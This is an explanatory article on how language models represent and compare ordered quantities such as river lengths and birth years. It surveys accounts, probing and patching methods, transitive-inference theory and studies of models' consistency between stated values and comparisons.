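# How language models represent ordering relations such as magnitude and date

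## What an ordering is and the ways a model could hold one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. After training on enough writing, it can often answer questions that compare two things, such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two people was born first. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have been trying to find out what inside the network makes these answers possible. Their work borrows from psychology, where experiments on comparison in humans and animals go back more than fifty years, and from measurement theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when numbers can represent a ranking.

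A model that correctly answers yes to "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" may store something like a length for each river, or it may have memorized the sentence "the Danube is longer than the Rhine" from its training text. This one answer isn't enough to tell which.

An ordering relation, such as "longer than", ranks items and has three properties, stated here with A ≻ B meaning "A outranks B". Asymmetry means that if A ≻ B, then B does not outrank A. Transitivity means that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. Completeness means that for any two different items, one outranks the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a relation with these properties a strict total order. Ties violate completeness, as when two people share a birth year, but an experimenter can leave tied pairs out.

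Transitivity matters most here, and many comparisons lack it. The encyclopedia gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments: someone prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. The preferences form a circle because each choice is based on a different attribute. Lengths cannot form such a circle. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length meant. A model's answers about the lengths of rivers could still form a circle, because the answers don't have to be transitive.

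### Four accounts of a correct answer

On the magnitude account, the model holds one value per item, here something like a length for each river, and compares two values when a question requires it. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for birth years. To answer whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Messi, the model would recall 1985 and 1987, compare them and pick the matching answer.

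In the pair-fact account, the model learns a separate fact for each pair of rivers, without representing their lengths. It learns that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, that the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and that the Danube is longer than the Elbe. It stores these facts independently, so it could lack the last one and still have the other two.

According to the relational account, a model orders two items once both names appear in the prompt, the text that the user supplies. It computes "the first outranks the second" and represents that result internally. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of a represented relation. Its prompts are sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio", and simple classifiers could read from the internals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether the relation was above,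 below, left or right. But the sentence supplied the relation, so the model did not have to work it out from what it had learned about watches and radios, as it would to order two rivers.

On the surface-cue account, the model's answer is a guess, which may favour the more famous name or the name that comes first in the question. Long rivers tend to be famous, so fame is probably a fairly good guide to a river's length, which makes this account hard to exclude.

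The magnitude account and the relational account are compatible, because the first concerns what the model stores and the second concerns what it computes after reading the question. A model could store a length for each river, then compare the two rivers in the prompt and represent the result, "the first is longer". The magnitude account needs some such step, since the model has to compare the lengths to answer. But the model would also end up representing an answer if it used a stored fact about the pair or a guess based on which river is more famous. A researcher who finds the answer inside the model has therefore learned little about where it came from.

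### Where a magnitude could sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Information is spread across this list. According to *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026), this makes the models powerful but also makes it hard to see where particular information is stored and how it affects behaviour.

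The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum at a token is called the residual stream. An internal state is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. The layers' outputs come from attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens. At a given token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies over part of what their states contain. MLP neurons work within a single token, where each neuron responds to some pattern in the state and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response.

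The models studied vary greatly in size. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, trained small transformers with a residual stream 256 numbers wide and four layers, each with eight attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. They also studied Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, which has 4,096 attention heads in total.

Attention heads in these models read only from the current token and earlier ones, which limits where a comparison can happen. In "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", the state at "Danube" can't reflect the words "longer" or "Rhine", because both come later. So either that state includes the river's length by default, along with much else, or the model has to look the length up at a later token. The model can't compare the two rivers before the token "Rhine".

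With these terms the magnitude account becomes a formula. Let h(x) be the internal state at the token of item x. Then

h(x) = c(x) + m(x)v

Here v is a vector that is the same for every item. The item's magnitude, m(x), determines how far the state extends along v. Everything else about the item goes into c(x), such as the facts that the Danube is a river and that it flows through Vienna. For two items a and b, the answer is that a is longer if m(a) − m(b) is positive and that b is longer if it is negative.

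A network could compute this easily, because it only requires a dot product, and weighted sums of this kind are the basic operation of every layer. Suppose v has length 1 and c(x) has no component along v. Then the dot product of v with h(x) is m(x), and the dot product of v with h(a) − h(b) is m(a) − m(b). If c(x) has a component along v, the comparison has an error that depends on which rivers are compared.

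The vector v is a magnitude direction. An answer direction instead encodes the outcome of the comparison ("yes, the first is longer"), so it would take the same value for the Danube and the Rhine as for the Volga and the Elbe.

The formula is one case of a broader idea, the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's internal states. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations* more cautiously says that it holds for at least some linguistic properties. The hypothesis might be false for magnitudes. Items could lie along a curve, or rivers and birth years could each have their own direction.

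### Counting the cost, and why any order fits a scale

To order 1,000 rivers, a model would store 1,000 magnitudes under the magnitude account, but 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 facts under the pair-fact account, one for each pair. Adding another river would require one more magnitude or 1,000 more facts.

This count somewhat overstates how much storage magnitudes save. A pair fact takes one bit, whereas a magnitude precise enough to separate 1,000 ranks takes about ten. The totals are therefore roughly 10,000 bits for magnitudes and 499,500 for pair facts, a factor of fifty rather than five hundred. Half a million bits is not much for a model with billions of parameters. Learning the pair facts seems harder than storing them, since the training text would have to contain hundreds of thousands of river comparisons that hardly anybody has reason to write down. In a more compact version of the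 pair-fact account, the model stores only the 999 facts about neighbours in the ranking and chains them together when a question requires it.

The magnitude account is attractive because it is economical, but that does not show it is true. Checking whether a scale fits a model's answers cannot settle the matter, because every finite strict order has a scale that fits it. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a way to build one item by item. Suppose the Rhine gets the number 1. The Danube is longer, so it gets a half more, 1.5 (a shorter river would have received half of the Rhine's number). The Dnieper is longer than the Rhine and shorter than the Danube, so it gets the mean of the two, 1.25. The same procedure can assign numbers to any further rivers.

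The resulting numbers do not measure kilometres, and they are not unique. Any strictly increasing rescaling, such as taking squares or logarithms, preserves the order. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes on the theory of choice, states that a relation on a finite set has a numerical representation of this kind if and only if it is a complete preference relation, which here means complete and transitive, with ties allowed.

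Suppose a model stores 499,500 separate facts, all of them true. Someone who collects its answers can build a scale that reproduces every one, even though the model contains no scale. Experiments therefore have to test whether the model itself has such a scale and uses it to answer.

### Probes, patching and erasure

Researchers test for a scale by training a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier that predicts a quantity from internal states. For rivers, training would fit a vector whose dot product with h(x) approximates the length of x. If the probe also works on rivers not used to fit it, the states contain length in a linearly readable form.

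A probe's success on the items it was fitted to is much weaker evidence of an ordering than success on new items. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a probe for 26 magnitudes on states with 4,096 dimensions. The probe fitted perfectly at every layer because the dimensions far outnumbered the values, so the fit could not show which layer was the best place to look. The paper therefore used other checks, including whether the main axis of variation among the 26 average states also followed the logarithm of magnitude. A probe can also do well by memorising which word goes with which label. To detect this, researchers introduced control tasks that give words random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* recounts. If a probe does equally well on random labels, its success is not evidence that the model represents the ordering.

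Even a valid probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. Testing whether it does requires changing the internal state and seeing whether the output changes.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run. Suppose the first prompt asks whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and the second asks whether it is longer than the Volga. The correct answers are yes and no. Copying the whole state at "Volga" over the state at "Rhine" should change the first answer to no. But this would happen under all four accounts, because the patch replaces everything the state holds about the river, including its fame and stored facts. Under the magnitude account, a narrower patch should be enough, one that changes the state along v from m(Rhine) to m(Volga) and leaves c(Rhine) as it was.

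A related method pushes the state h along the direction without using anything from a second run. El-Shangiti and colleagues applied the update h ← h + αv/‖v‖ at the last token of the second item, where v is the direction their regression found, ‖v‖ is its length and α sets the size of the push. Any strong push may disturb a model, so they also pushed in random directions and compared the effects. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* uses the same kind of control, with ten random directions.

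Erasure removes a direction instead. The simplest form subtracts each state's component along v, which puts all items at the same point on the scale. If the model's comparisons then drop to chance, it needed that direction. If they stay accurate, the model either had another way to get the answer or never used the direction. Russin and colleagues erased the rank direction at every layer and, in Qwen3-32B, at every mention of an item. Erasing it at only some layers might let a later layer rebuild what an earlier one had lost.

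### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about consistency, pairs that never occurred in training, edits to one item, and symbolic distance, which is the number of ranks between two items in an order.

| Account | Consistency | Untrained pairs | Symbolic distance | Editing one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | One order, with slips between close items | Correct wherever the magnitudes are | Distant pairs easier | All its comparisons shift together |
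| Pair fact | No guarantee | Chance, unless the model chains facts | No built-in effect; distant pairs harder with chaining | No single direction moves them all |
| Relational | Depends on what feeds the computation | Depends on what feeds the computation | Depends on what feeds the computation | Editing the result changes this answer only |
| Surface cue | One order if the cue is a single quantity such as fame | About as good as trained pairs | Distant pairs easier if the cue tracks length | Only edits to the cue matter |

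Consistent answers don't show that a model compares lengths. If it stores a separate fact for each pair of rivers, its answers will agree with each other as long as they are true, because the real lengths are consistent. A model that always picks the more famous river is also consistent, but it orders rivers by fame. Mistakes are more informative. Suppose a model wrongly ranks the Rhine as longer than the Danube. If it compares magnitudes, it must also misplace the Dnieper, whose true length lies between theirs, by ranking it either below the Rhine or above the Danube. If it stores each pair separately, it can get one pair wrong and the others right.

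Comparing two items that were never paired in training involves transitive inference, the step from "A outranks B" and "B outranks C" to "A outranks C". Russin and colleagues begin with windmills and toasters, which hardly anyone has ever compared, though everyone can say at once which is larger. They contrast this with being told that Leo is taller than Max, Owen taller than Zoe and Max taller than Owen, where most people would have to reason step by step to place Leo above Zoe. The magnitude account explains the windmill kind of inference without deduction, because once each item has a value, any pair can be compared directly. Pigeons and rats pass tests of transitive inference, and some psychologists explain their success in a similar way, by an ordered continuum that builds up gradually. Experimenters can choose which comparisons a small network is trained on, but it is hard to know which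 ones a large language model's training text contained.

The symbolic distance effect is the finding that comparisons get easier as symbolic distance grows. Russin and colleagues derive it from stored ranks with a little noise. Let d be the distance between two items, and let the model read the difference in rank with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. It answers correctly whenever the noise does not reverse the sign of the difference, so

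P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, the value they use for illustration, the model gets 63% of neighbouring pairs right and about 98% of pairs six ranks apart.

Chaining pair facts has the reverse effect and makes distant pairs harder, because the model has to step along the ranking from one item to the other, and more steps give it more chances to fail. In the version that Russin and colleagues work out, the model has a limit of one to five steps, drawn at random, and guesses if it needs more. A pair two steps apart falls within the limit four times in five, so the model answers 90% of such pairs correctly, including lucky guesses. When the items are six steps apart, the model always has to guess and is right half the time.

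A distance effect is therefore evidence against chaining. It is weaker evidence against surface cues, because rivers that differ greatly in length often also differ greatly in fame.

Editing one item separates the accounts best, provided that the experimenter checks which way the answers change. If the model compares magnitudes, raising the Rhine's magnitude far enough should turn "the Danube is longer" into "the Rhine is longer", and lowering it should leave the answer unchanged. A smaller increase should be enough to put the Rhine ahead of the Dnieper. El-Shangiti and colleagues counted the share of answers that changed in either direction, which is a looser test, since an edit that only confused the model could also change answers. Comparison with random directions helps rule out confusion, but not the possibility that the probe, trained on lengths, has in part found fame. In that case,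 a push along its direction would make the model represent the Rhine as more famous as well as longer. Separating the two effects requires pairs in which the longer river is less famous, such as the Thames and the Vilyuy, a Siberian river several times as long that few people outside Russia could name.

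## Why learning from single comparisons can produce a scale

A language model's training text sometimes gives magnitudes directly, such as the Danube's length in kilometres, but often it only gives the order of two things. Simple learners can form a scale from such comparisons alone, and whether they do depends mostly on how they encode a pair of items.

Psychologists have a standard task for testing whether a learner can infer an order from single comparisons. The experimenter picks seven items with a hidden order, from A at the top to G at the bottom, and trains the learner only on the six neighbouring pairs, from A–B to F–G. The test uses the other fifteen pairs, such as B–D. Counting wins doesn't help much, because each item from B to F wins one comparison in training and loses one.

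### The seven-item case

Suppose the learner has one adjustable number, or weight, for each item, and responds to a pair with the difference of the two weights. For A–B the output is r(A) − r(B), and a positive output means that the first item ranks higher. The margin is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. Training each neighbouring pair to a margin of 1 gives six equations:

r(A) − r(B) = 1, r(B) − r(C) = 1, and so on down to r(F) − r(G) = 1

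These constraints fix the gaps between the weights but not their level. The values 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 satisfy them, and so do 106 to 100. Training methods commonly favour small weights, often by penalising the sum of their squares. That sum is 91 for the values from 6 to 0 and 28 for 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, which is the lowest possible with these gaps. A learner trained this way therefore ends up with a centred, evenly spaced scale. The margin is 2 between B and D and 6 between A and G, although neither pair occurred in training.

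These answers are transitive because of the code, not the preference for small weights. Any learner that answers by subtracting one number from another gives answers that follow the order of the numbers. Adding the equations for B–C and C–D cancels r(C) and leaves r(B) − r(D) = 2, whatever the level of the scale.

A learner could instead have a separate weight for each pair. Training would set the weights for the six neighbouring pairs to 1. The weight for B–D would stay at 0, because no training pair changes it and the preference for small weights keeps it there. This learner would get every training pair right but have to guess on the rest. It needs six weights, one fewer than the scale.

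*Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues, 2026) applied ordinary least squares to this kind of task. The method produced item ranks, transitive choices and a symbolic distance effect without any built-in assumption of order. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes a characteristic error of subtraction in a small network. When the network had placed two items at the wrong extremes of its scale, the large difference between them produced a confident wrong answer.

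### Mixing item codes with pair codes

A network with a hidden layer falls between these two learners. It combines the items nonlinearly, so part of its response depends on each item separately and part depends on the particular pair. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single number, the conjunctivity factor α, determines how such a learner behaves on the task.

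Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, define α by how similar the network's codes for different pairs are. Let s be the similarity of a pair to itself, o the similarity of two pairs that share one item in the same position, and d the similarity of two pairs that share none. Then

α = 1 − 2(o − d)/(s − d)

A learner has a pure item code (α = 0) if it treats two pairs that share one item as halfway between distinct and identical. It is a lookup table (α = 1) if it treats those pairs as entirely distinct. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, has an α of about 0.15.

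In between, the output for items X and Y is r(X) − r(Y) + t(X,Y), where t is the part specific to the pair. Among all combinations that fit the training pairs, the learner settles on the one with the lowest cost:

cost = 2/(1 − α) · Σr² + 1/α · Σt²

Here each trained pair counts once. At α = 0.15, the penalty for fitting the six pairs is 65.9 with the scale alone, 40 with the lookup table alone, and 24.0 with both. Using both gives the smallest penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the weights, so two moderate contributions add less than one large one. A preference for small weights therefore leads, by itself, to a mixture of scale and table. But the pair weights are zero for every pair outside the training set, so the ranks alone determine all the new comparisons.

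For seven items and an exact fit, with j running from 1 for A to 7 for G, Cheng and Lippl's formula for the ranks becomes

r_j = sinh((4 − j)λ) / (sinh 4λ − sinh 3λ), where cosh λ = 1/(1 − α)

The function sinh is nearly straight close to zero and gets steeper further out, so the scale is compressed in the middle and stretched at the ends. At α = 0.15 the ranks are 1.20, 0.62, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.62 and −1.20. The resulting margins are:

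| Pair | Item code only (α = 0) | α = 0.15 | α = 0.5 | Pair code only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any neighbours (trained) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C–E | 2 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B–D | 2 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A–C | 2 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0 |
| B–F | 4 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A–G | 6 | 2.40 | 0.73 | 0 |

A larger margin should mean more accurate answers, because it takes more noise to reverse. The column for α = 0.15 then reproduces three patterns that psychologists have reported in people and animals. B–F, whose items are further apart, is easier than B–D, which is the symbolic distance effect. A–C is easier than B–D although both pairs are two ranks apart, which is the terminal-item effect, an advantage for pairs that include the top or bottom item. The trained pair B–C is easier than B–D although its items are closer together, which is the memorisation effect. The pure item code does not produce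 this third pattern.

The margins stay positive for every α below 1, but they can become tiny. At α = 0.5, a little noise would reduce the learner to guessing on C–E, but it would still do fairly well on A–G.

### The special position of the end items

Because A always wins in training and G always loses, a learner can answer any question about either one correctly without having learned an order. Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso dealt with this problem in a 1971 study of young children using rods of different lengths. As *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* recounts, they trained the children on four neighbouring pairs so that they could then test them on B and D, a pair that included neither the longest rod nor the shortest. The same precaution applies to networks, because a high average over all untrained pairs may come largely from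 pairs that include an end item.

The end items also explain how the middle items get ranked. Suppose a learner with item codes starts with every weight at zero and improves by small steps. In the first step, A rises and G falls, while the others stay where they are because each has a win and a loss that cancel. The error on A–B is now smaller than the error on B–C, so in the next step B's win over C raises B more than its loss to A lowers it. Later steps rank the remaining items in the same way, working inwards from both ends.

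If training stops early or penalises large weights, the learner will keep some of this unevenness even with a pure item code. With α = 0 and a suitable penalty, the general version of Cheng and Lippl's formula gives exactly the ranks listed above for α = 0.15. The trained pairs then get no extra margin, so C–D, at 0.26, is harder than B–D. Distance and terminal-item effects can therefore appear without a memorisation effect.

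All of this assumes that training changes only the network's output weights and leaves its coding of pairs fixed. Lippl and colleagues found that networks in the "rich regime", which also change their internal features during training, did poorly on transitive inference, even though learning features helps on many other tasks. These networks also minimised the size of their hidden weights, but they arrived at a local encoding without transitivity. Transformers learn their own features, so the theory does not guarantee that they will form a scale.

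### Networks that store links as a map

Evidence from a different task suggests that transformers often learn more than a lookup table. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise the links of a graph in which many separate paths of equal length branch out from one root. They also trained the models to give the full route from the root to the end of some of these paths, then tested them on the remaining paths, whose links the models had learned one at a time.

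If a model relied on lookup, it would have to chain one lookup per link along the path to find the right branch at the root, which should be extremely hard to learn without help on the intermediate steps. Yet the models succeeded even on very large graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to how the nodes' vectors are arranged. In a lookup table, the vectors are arbitrary and a separate matrix W records which nodes are linked, so the score for nodes u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where Φ(u) is the vector for u. In what they call geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), and the vectors reflect how far apart two nodes are, even if those nodes never occurred together in training.

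They could not fully explain why this geometry appears. It appeared without any training on routes, and even where it was no more compact than a table. In a much simpler two-layer model, they traced it to training's tendency to pick out the broadest patterns in the graph first, but they leave the question open for transformers.

The result applies only partly to orderings. A link between two nodes marks them as neighbours without ranking one above the other, and for the large graphs the models had to train on each link in both directions. A network that stored the chain from A to G in this way might well arrange it in a line, but it would still need to learn which end was the top.

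### Transformers trained on neighbouring pairs

Two studies tested small transformers directly on ordered pairs. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used seven images of handwritten characters and a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In one arm of the experiment, the order of the images stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. Each training example contained unrelated images with random labels, followed by a query about two images that were neighbours in the order.

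The network answered above chance at every symbolic distance, and its accuracy rose with distance. It showed a strong terminal-item effect but no clear memorisation effect. Under the theory, this pattern seems to fit a nearly pure item code whose weights stayed small better than it fits the mixture with α = 0.15, though Geerts and colleagues did not measure α.

They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the final internal states for all pairs of items. The main direction accounted for about 41% of the variance. Pairs were ordered along it by the signed distance between the two items' ranks, from G–A at one end to A–G at the other, with pairs of neighbouring items in the middle. Since each state belongs to a pair, the direction represents a graded answer to the comparison. This fits well with a network that subtracts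 ranks, but it does not show whether or where the network stores the rank of a single item.

In the other arm, each example had new images in a new random order, and the context gave the order of all six neighbouring pairs. In training, the question was always about one of those pairs. After about 12,000 training steps, the network rather suddenly became good at these questions, but it never learned to answer untrained pairs from the middle of the order, such as B–D. It beat chance on untrained pairs that included A or G, but those can be answered without working out the order.

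The reason was that attention heads in the second layer found where the questioned pair occurred in the context and copied the label that followed it. Researchers call this arrangement an induction circuit. Geerts and colleagues removed all but two of the second-layer heads, keeping one that the network always needed and one other. Accuracy then depended on how strongly that other head attended to the correct label. The circuit can only look up pairs that appear in the prompt, so it has no label to copy for B–D, which does not appear there.

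When the training questions included distant pairs, the network learned to answer them from the context, so its architecture didn't prevent this. Its correct transitive answers showed no distance effect, which means the absence of that effect doesn't rule out inference.

In a further experiment, Geerts and colleagues trained a network on linear regression problems instead. The context pairs each input x with an output Wx, and the matrix W changes from one example to the next. Without any training on orderings, this network made transitive inferences from neighbouring pairs in the prompt. It showed distance and terminal-item effects and had no induction circuit. The main direction in its final states accounted for about 72% of the variance and again arranged pairs by distance. They argue that regression trains the network to give each item its own number, and that a preference for small weights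 favours one consistent order over separate memorised pairs. The calculations above support only the first part of this explanation. A network that already codes by item will get a scale, but a preference for small weights would not by itself make a network switch from coding pairs to coding items.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) examines more directly how a network represents each item. The network is a one-layer transformer with roughly 50,000 parameters, and each item is its own token, as a word would be. Singh trained versions with 10, 15 and 20 items on neighbouring pairs in both directions, then tested them on all the other pairs. With 15 items, the network trains on 14 pairs and is tested on the remaining 91.

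The networks learned the training pairs almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as a single line came to account for more of the variance among the items' vectors. In the 15-item network, an item's position on that line correlated at 0.96 with its true rank at the best point in training. Accuracy on distant pairs had reached its ceiling by then and could no longer vary with distance, so Singh instead measured confidence, as the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong answers. Both confidence and the separation of the two items along the line grew with symbolic distance.

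Singh reports all results from the point in training when accuracy on distant pairs peaked, and so used the test pairs to choose which version of the network to study. With further training, both that accuracy and the line deteriorated. Singh also did not edit the vectors, so it remains possible that the network did not use the line to answer.

Singh also proves that if a network compares items along one fixed direction and must separate each neighbouring pair by at least a set margin, the smallest vectors that meet these conditions lie on a straight line with equal gaps. The trained networks instead had wider gaps near the ends, which Singh attributes to the end items appearing in only one training pair each. But the proof already accounts for this and still gives equal gaps. Mixed codes, or a penalty that keeps the network from reaching the full margin, would widen the gaps near the ends,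 as in the seven-item case, where the successive gaps from A to D are 0.58, 0.36 and 0.26.

For comparison, Singh examined Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, without training it further. Singh gave the model the digits 0 to 9, the months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", each on its own. The adjectives formed an orderly line. The digits did too, with a correlation of about 0.81, but only along the second component, because "0" lay far from the other digits and dominated the first. The months followed their order weakly, with a correlation of 0.41.

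Singh takes the weak result for months as a sign that the model arranges them in a circle, since December leads back to January. That may be right, but a poor fit to a line doesn't favor a circle over other arrangements. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle can have any correlation from 0 to 0.79 with their order, depending on the angle at which the line crosses the circle, and so can points in a shapeless cloud. A direct test would check whether the months form a loop.

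### From artificial items to text

These small networks show that a scale can arise from comparisons alone, without stated magnitudes. A language model may have learned its scales differently, because its training text states many river lengths and birth dates directly. It could learn each value from those statements without using comparisons. Finding a magnitude direction for rivers would not reveal whether comparisons or stated lengths produced it.

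Cheng and Lippl further trained four small Llama and Qwen models on new orders of nine items, such as invented sports teams. The models generalised to untrained pairs, and for the teams they usually showed a distance effect and a terminal-item effect. Prior knowledge also affected the results, as most of the models did better on orders of poker hands when the order matched the hands' real strength than when it was reversed.

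Real comparisons also sometimes contradict each other, because of errors or because the relation is not fully transitive. To study this, Cheng and Lippl added one exception to the nine-item order, a training pair in which the sixth item outranks the fourth. A learner with a pure item code gives the fourth, fifth and sixth items equal ranks and never learns the exception. A learner with a mixed code can memorise it, but its ranks then typically rise from the fourth item to the sixth, and this distortion spreads to other items. If α is too large, or the penalty on weights too strong, the learner wrongly puts the seventh item above the third. The language models had the same weakness. They were mostly reliable on pairs from the same side of the exception, but some scored below 50% on pairs that spanned it.

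The artificial tasks are also simpler than real text. The theory gives the items unrelated codes, whereas a language model's states for two rivers differ according to the rivers' fame, country and much else. Training includes every neighbouring pair, which real text rarely does. Geerts and colleagues gave the network both items in a single token, while in a sentence the two names are at separate tokens. Small networks also vary in how they solve the task. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports several kinds of solution that predict different behaviour, and people's answers in a large experiment were inconsistent with one class of them.

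The spacing of a scale may give some indication of its source. Training on comparisons of neighbours, all to the same margin, produces roughly evenly spaced ranks, perhaps with some stretching at the ends, because a statement like "the Rhine is longer than the Elbe" doesn't include the size of the difference. The Rhine is about 140 kilometres longer than the Elbe, and the Dnieper is nearly 1,000 kilometres longer than the Rhine. If a model's internal scale put the Dnieper about seven times as far from the Rhine as the Elbe, the model must have learned from more than bare comparisons of neighbours.

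## Whether models' comparisons agree with the values they state

If a model compares two rivers by their stored lengths, its choice of the longer river should match the lengths it gives when asked for each one separately. Researchers can check this by asking the model questions, without access to its internal states.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested on a large scale whether models' comparisons agree with the values they state. One example uses the Breg, a 49-kilometre headwater of the Danube, and the Krka, a 73-kilometre river in Croatia. Qwen3-32B gave their lengths as 120 and 76 kilometres, which would make the Krka shorter. When asked which river is shorter, however, it correctly chose the Breg.

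Asking a model to compare many pairs directly, and also to state the value of each item, gives three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct answers that are correct. Numerical accuracy is the share of pairs whose stated values are in the right order, even if the values themselves are off. Internal consistency is the share of direct answers that match the order of the stated values, whether both are right or both are wrong.

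Some agreement is likely even if the model never uses its stated values to compare, because both kinds of answer tend to be correct. Suppose a model has a pairwise accuracy of 70% and a numerical accuracy of 85%. Its internal consistency could be from 55% to 85%, and would be 64% if the two errors were independent.

### Ten attributes and ten models

Lehmann and colleagues took items from Wikidata, an open database, for ten attributes: atomic number, building height, mountain height, city population, country population, the heat of chilli peppers, social-media followers, river length, stadium capacity and university enrolment. For each attribute, they used up to 1,000 of the most popular items and paired each with two random partners, one from the lower half of the ranking and one from the upper half, so the pairs ranged from near ties to large gaps.

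They asked about each pair in twelve prompts, using six wordings (three for the larger item and three for the smaller) with the names in both orders. They asked for each value in three wordings and kept the reply in which the model was most confident. The ten models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy throughout, so the models would have made fewer mistakes by stating both values and comparing them. The smallest models barely beat chance on the pairwise questions. Pairwise accuracy rose with size, but numerical accuracy did not always rise, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for sorting data: methods that ask for a value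 for each item typically do best on factual attributes, such as athletes' heights.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. When a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues used the one closest to the truth. They also kept only one of three replies for each value, but counted all twelve direct prompts. Llama-3-8B failed to give a usable number 11% of the time on average, and nearly half the time for one attribute. The researchers dropped the affected pairs, which may have been the harder ones. But none of this explains why the direct answers often changed when the order of the two names was reversed.

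### Mention order, popularity and co-occurrence

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues. The first was mention order, meaning which name comes first in the question. The second was popularity, which they measured by page views. The third was co-occurrence, for which they used word embeddings (vectors that reflect the contexts in which words appear) to check whether a name was closer to words like "longest" or "shortest".

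These cues often favour the right answer. The more popular item was larger in 68% of the country pairs and 61% of the river pairs, but in only 24% of the pairs of chemical elements, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the familiar ones. *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (2020) had already reported this overlap in tests of older models. In 60–70% of its pairs, the larger item also had more links.

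To separate the cues, Lehmann and colleagues sorted the questions by four yes-or-no properties: whether the larger item was the more popular one, whether it came first, whether co-occurrence favoured it, and whether the model's stated values ranked the pair correctly. They then cut each of the sixteen resulting groups to the size of the smallest. In the remaining questions, each cue favours the right answer exactly half the time, regardless of the other cues.

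They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

RR = P(correct | cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | cue favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. The table also converts each ratio into accuracies for a model that gets half of the subset right.

| Cue | Risk ratio | Accuracy when the cue is right | Accuracy when the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention order | Nearly 2 in Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 33% |
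| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 | 52–56% | 44–48% |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 | 51–53% | 47–49% |
| Model's own stated values | About 1.5 in the largest models | 60% | 40% |

Mention order was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model, though some models favoured the first name and others the second. In most of the small and medium-sized models, it affected comparisons more than the values the model stated.

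A model that always followed its stated values would have an infinite risk ratio in the last row, because it would be wrong whenever they were. The ratio of 1.5 corresponds to following them on roughly 60% of the questions. But the subset is unusual because the model's stated values are wrong on half of its questions, and for a good model such questions are rare and probably hard. Noise in the stated values also pulls the ratio towards 1. Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing ratios between models, since the same gain in accuracy gives a higher ratio when the starting accuracy is low.

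They also trained a logistic regression, which they call a meta-predictor, to predict a model's choices from the surface cues alone. On average, it predicted 59% to 70% of the choices correctly, depending on the model. It was more accurate than predictions from the stated values for the smallest models, but less accurate for the larger ones.

When the cues and the stated values favoured the same item, the choice could not show which of them mattered. Lehmann and colleagues therefore repeated those questions with the names swapped. OLMo-2-7B often changed its answer, but OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-24B kept theirs about four times in five.

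### Near ties and what a stated value is

Two noisy readings of nearly equal lengths will often disagree about which is longer, even if both come from the same stored scale. This noise could explain some of the inconsistency, but it would not explain a preference for the first name over the second.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that models switch between comparing values and relying on cues, and that larger models switch more sensibly. When the 32-billion-parameter models' choices followed their stated values, those values were about 0.79 standard deviations further apart than when the choices followed the cues. The difference was about 0.04 at 1 billion parameters.

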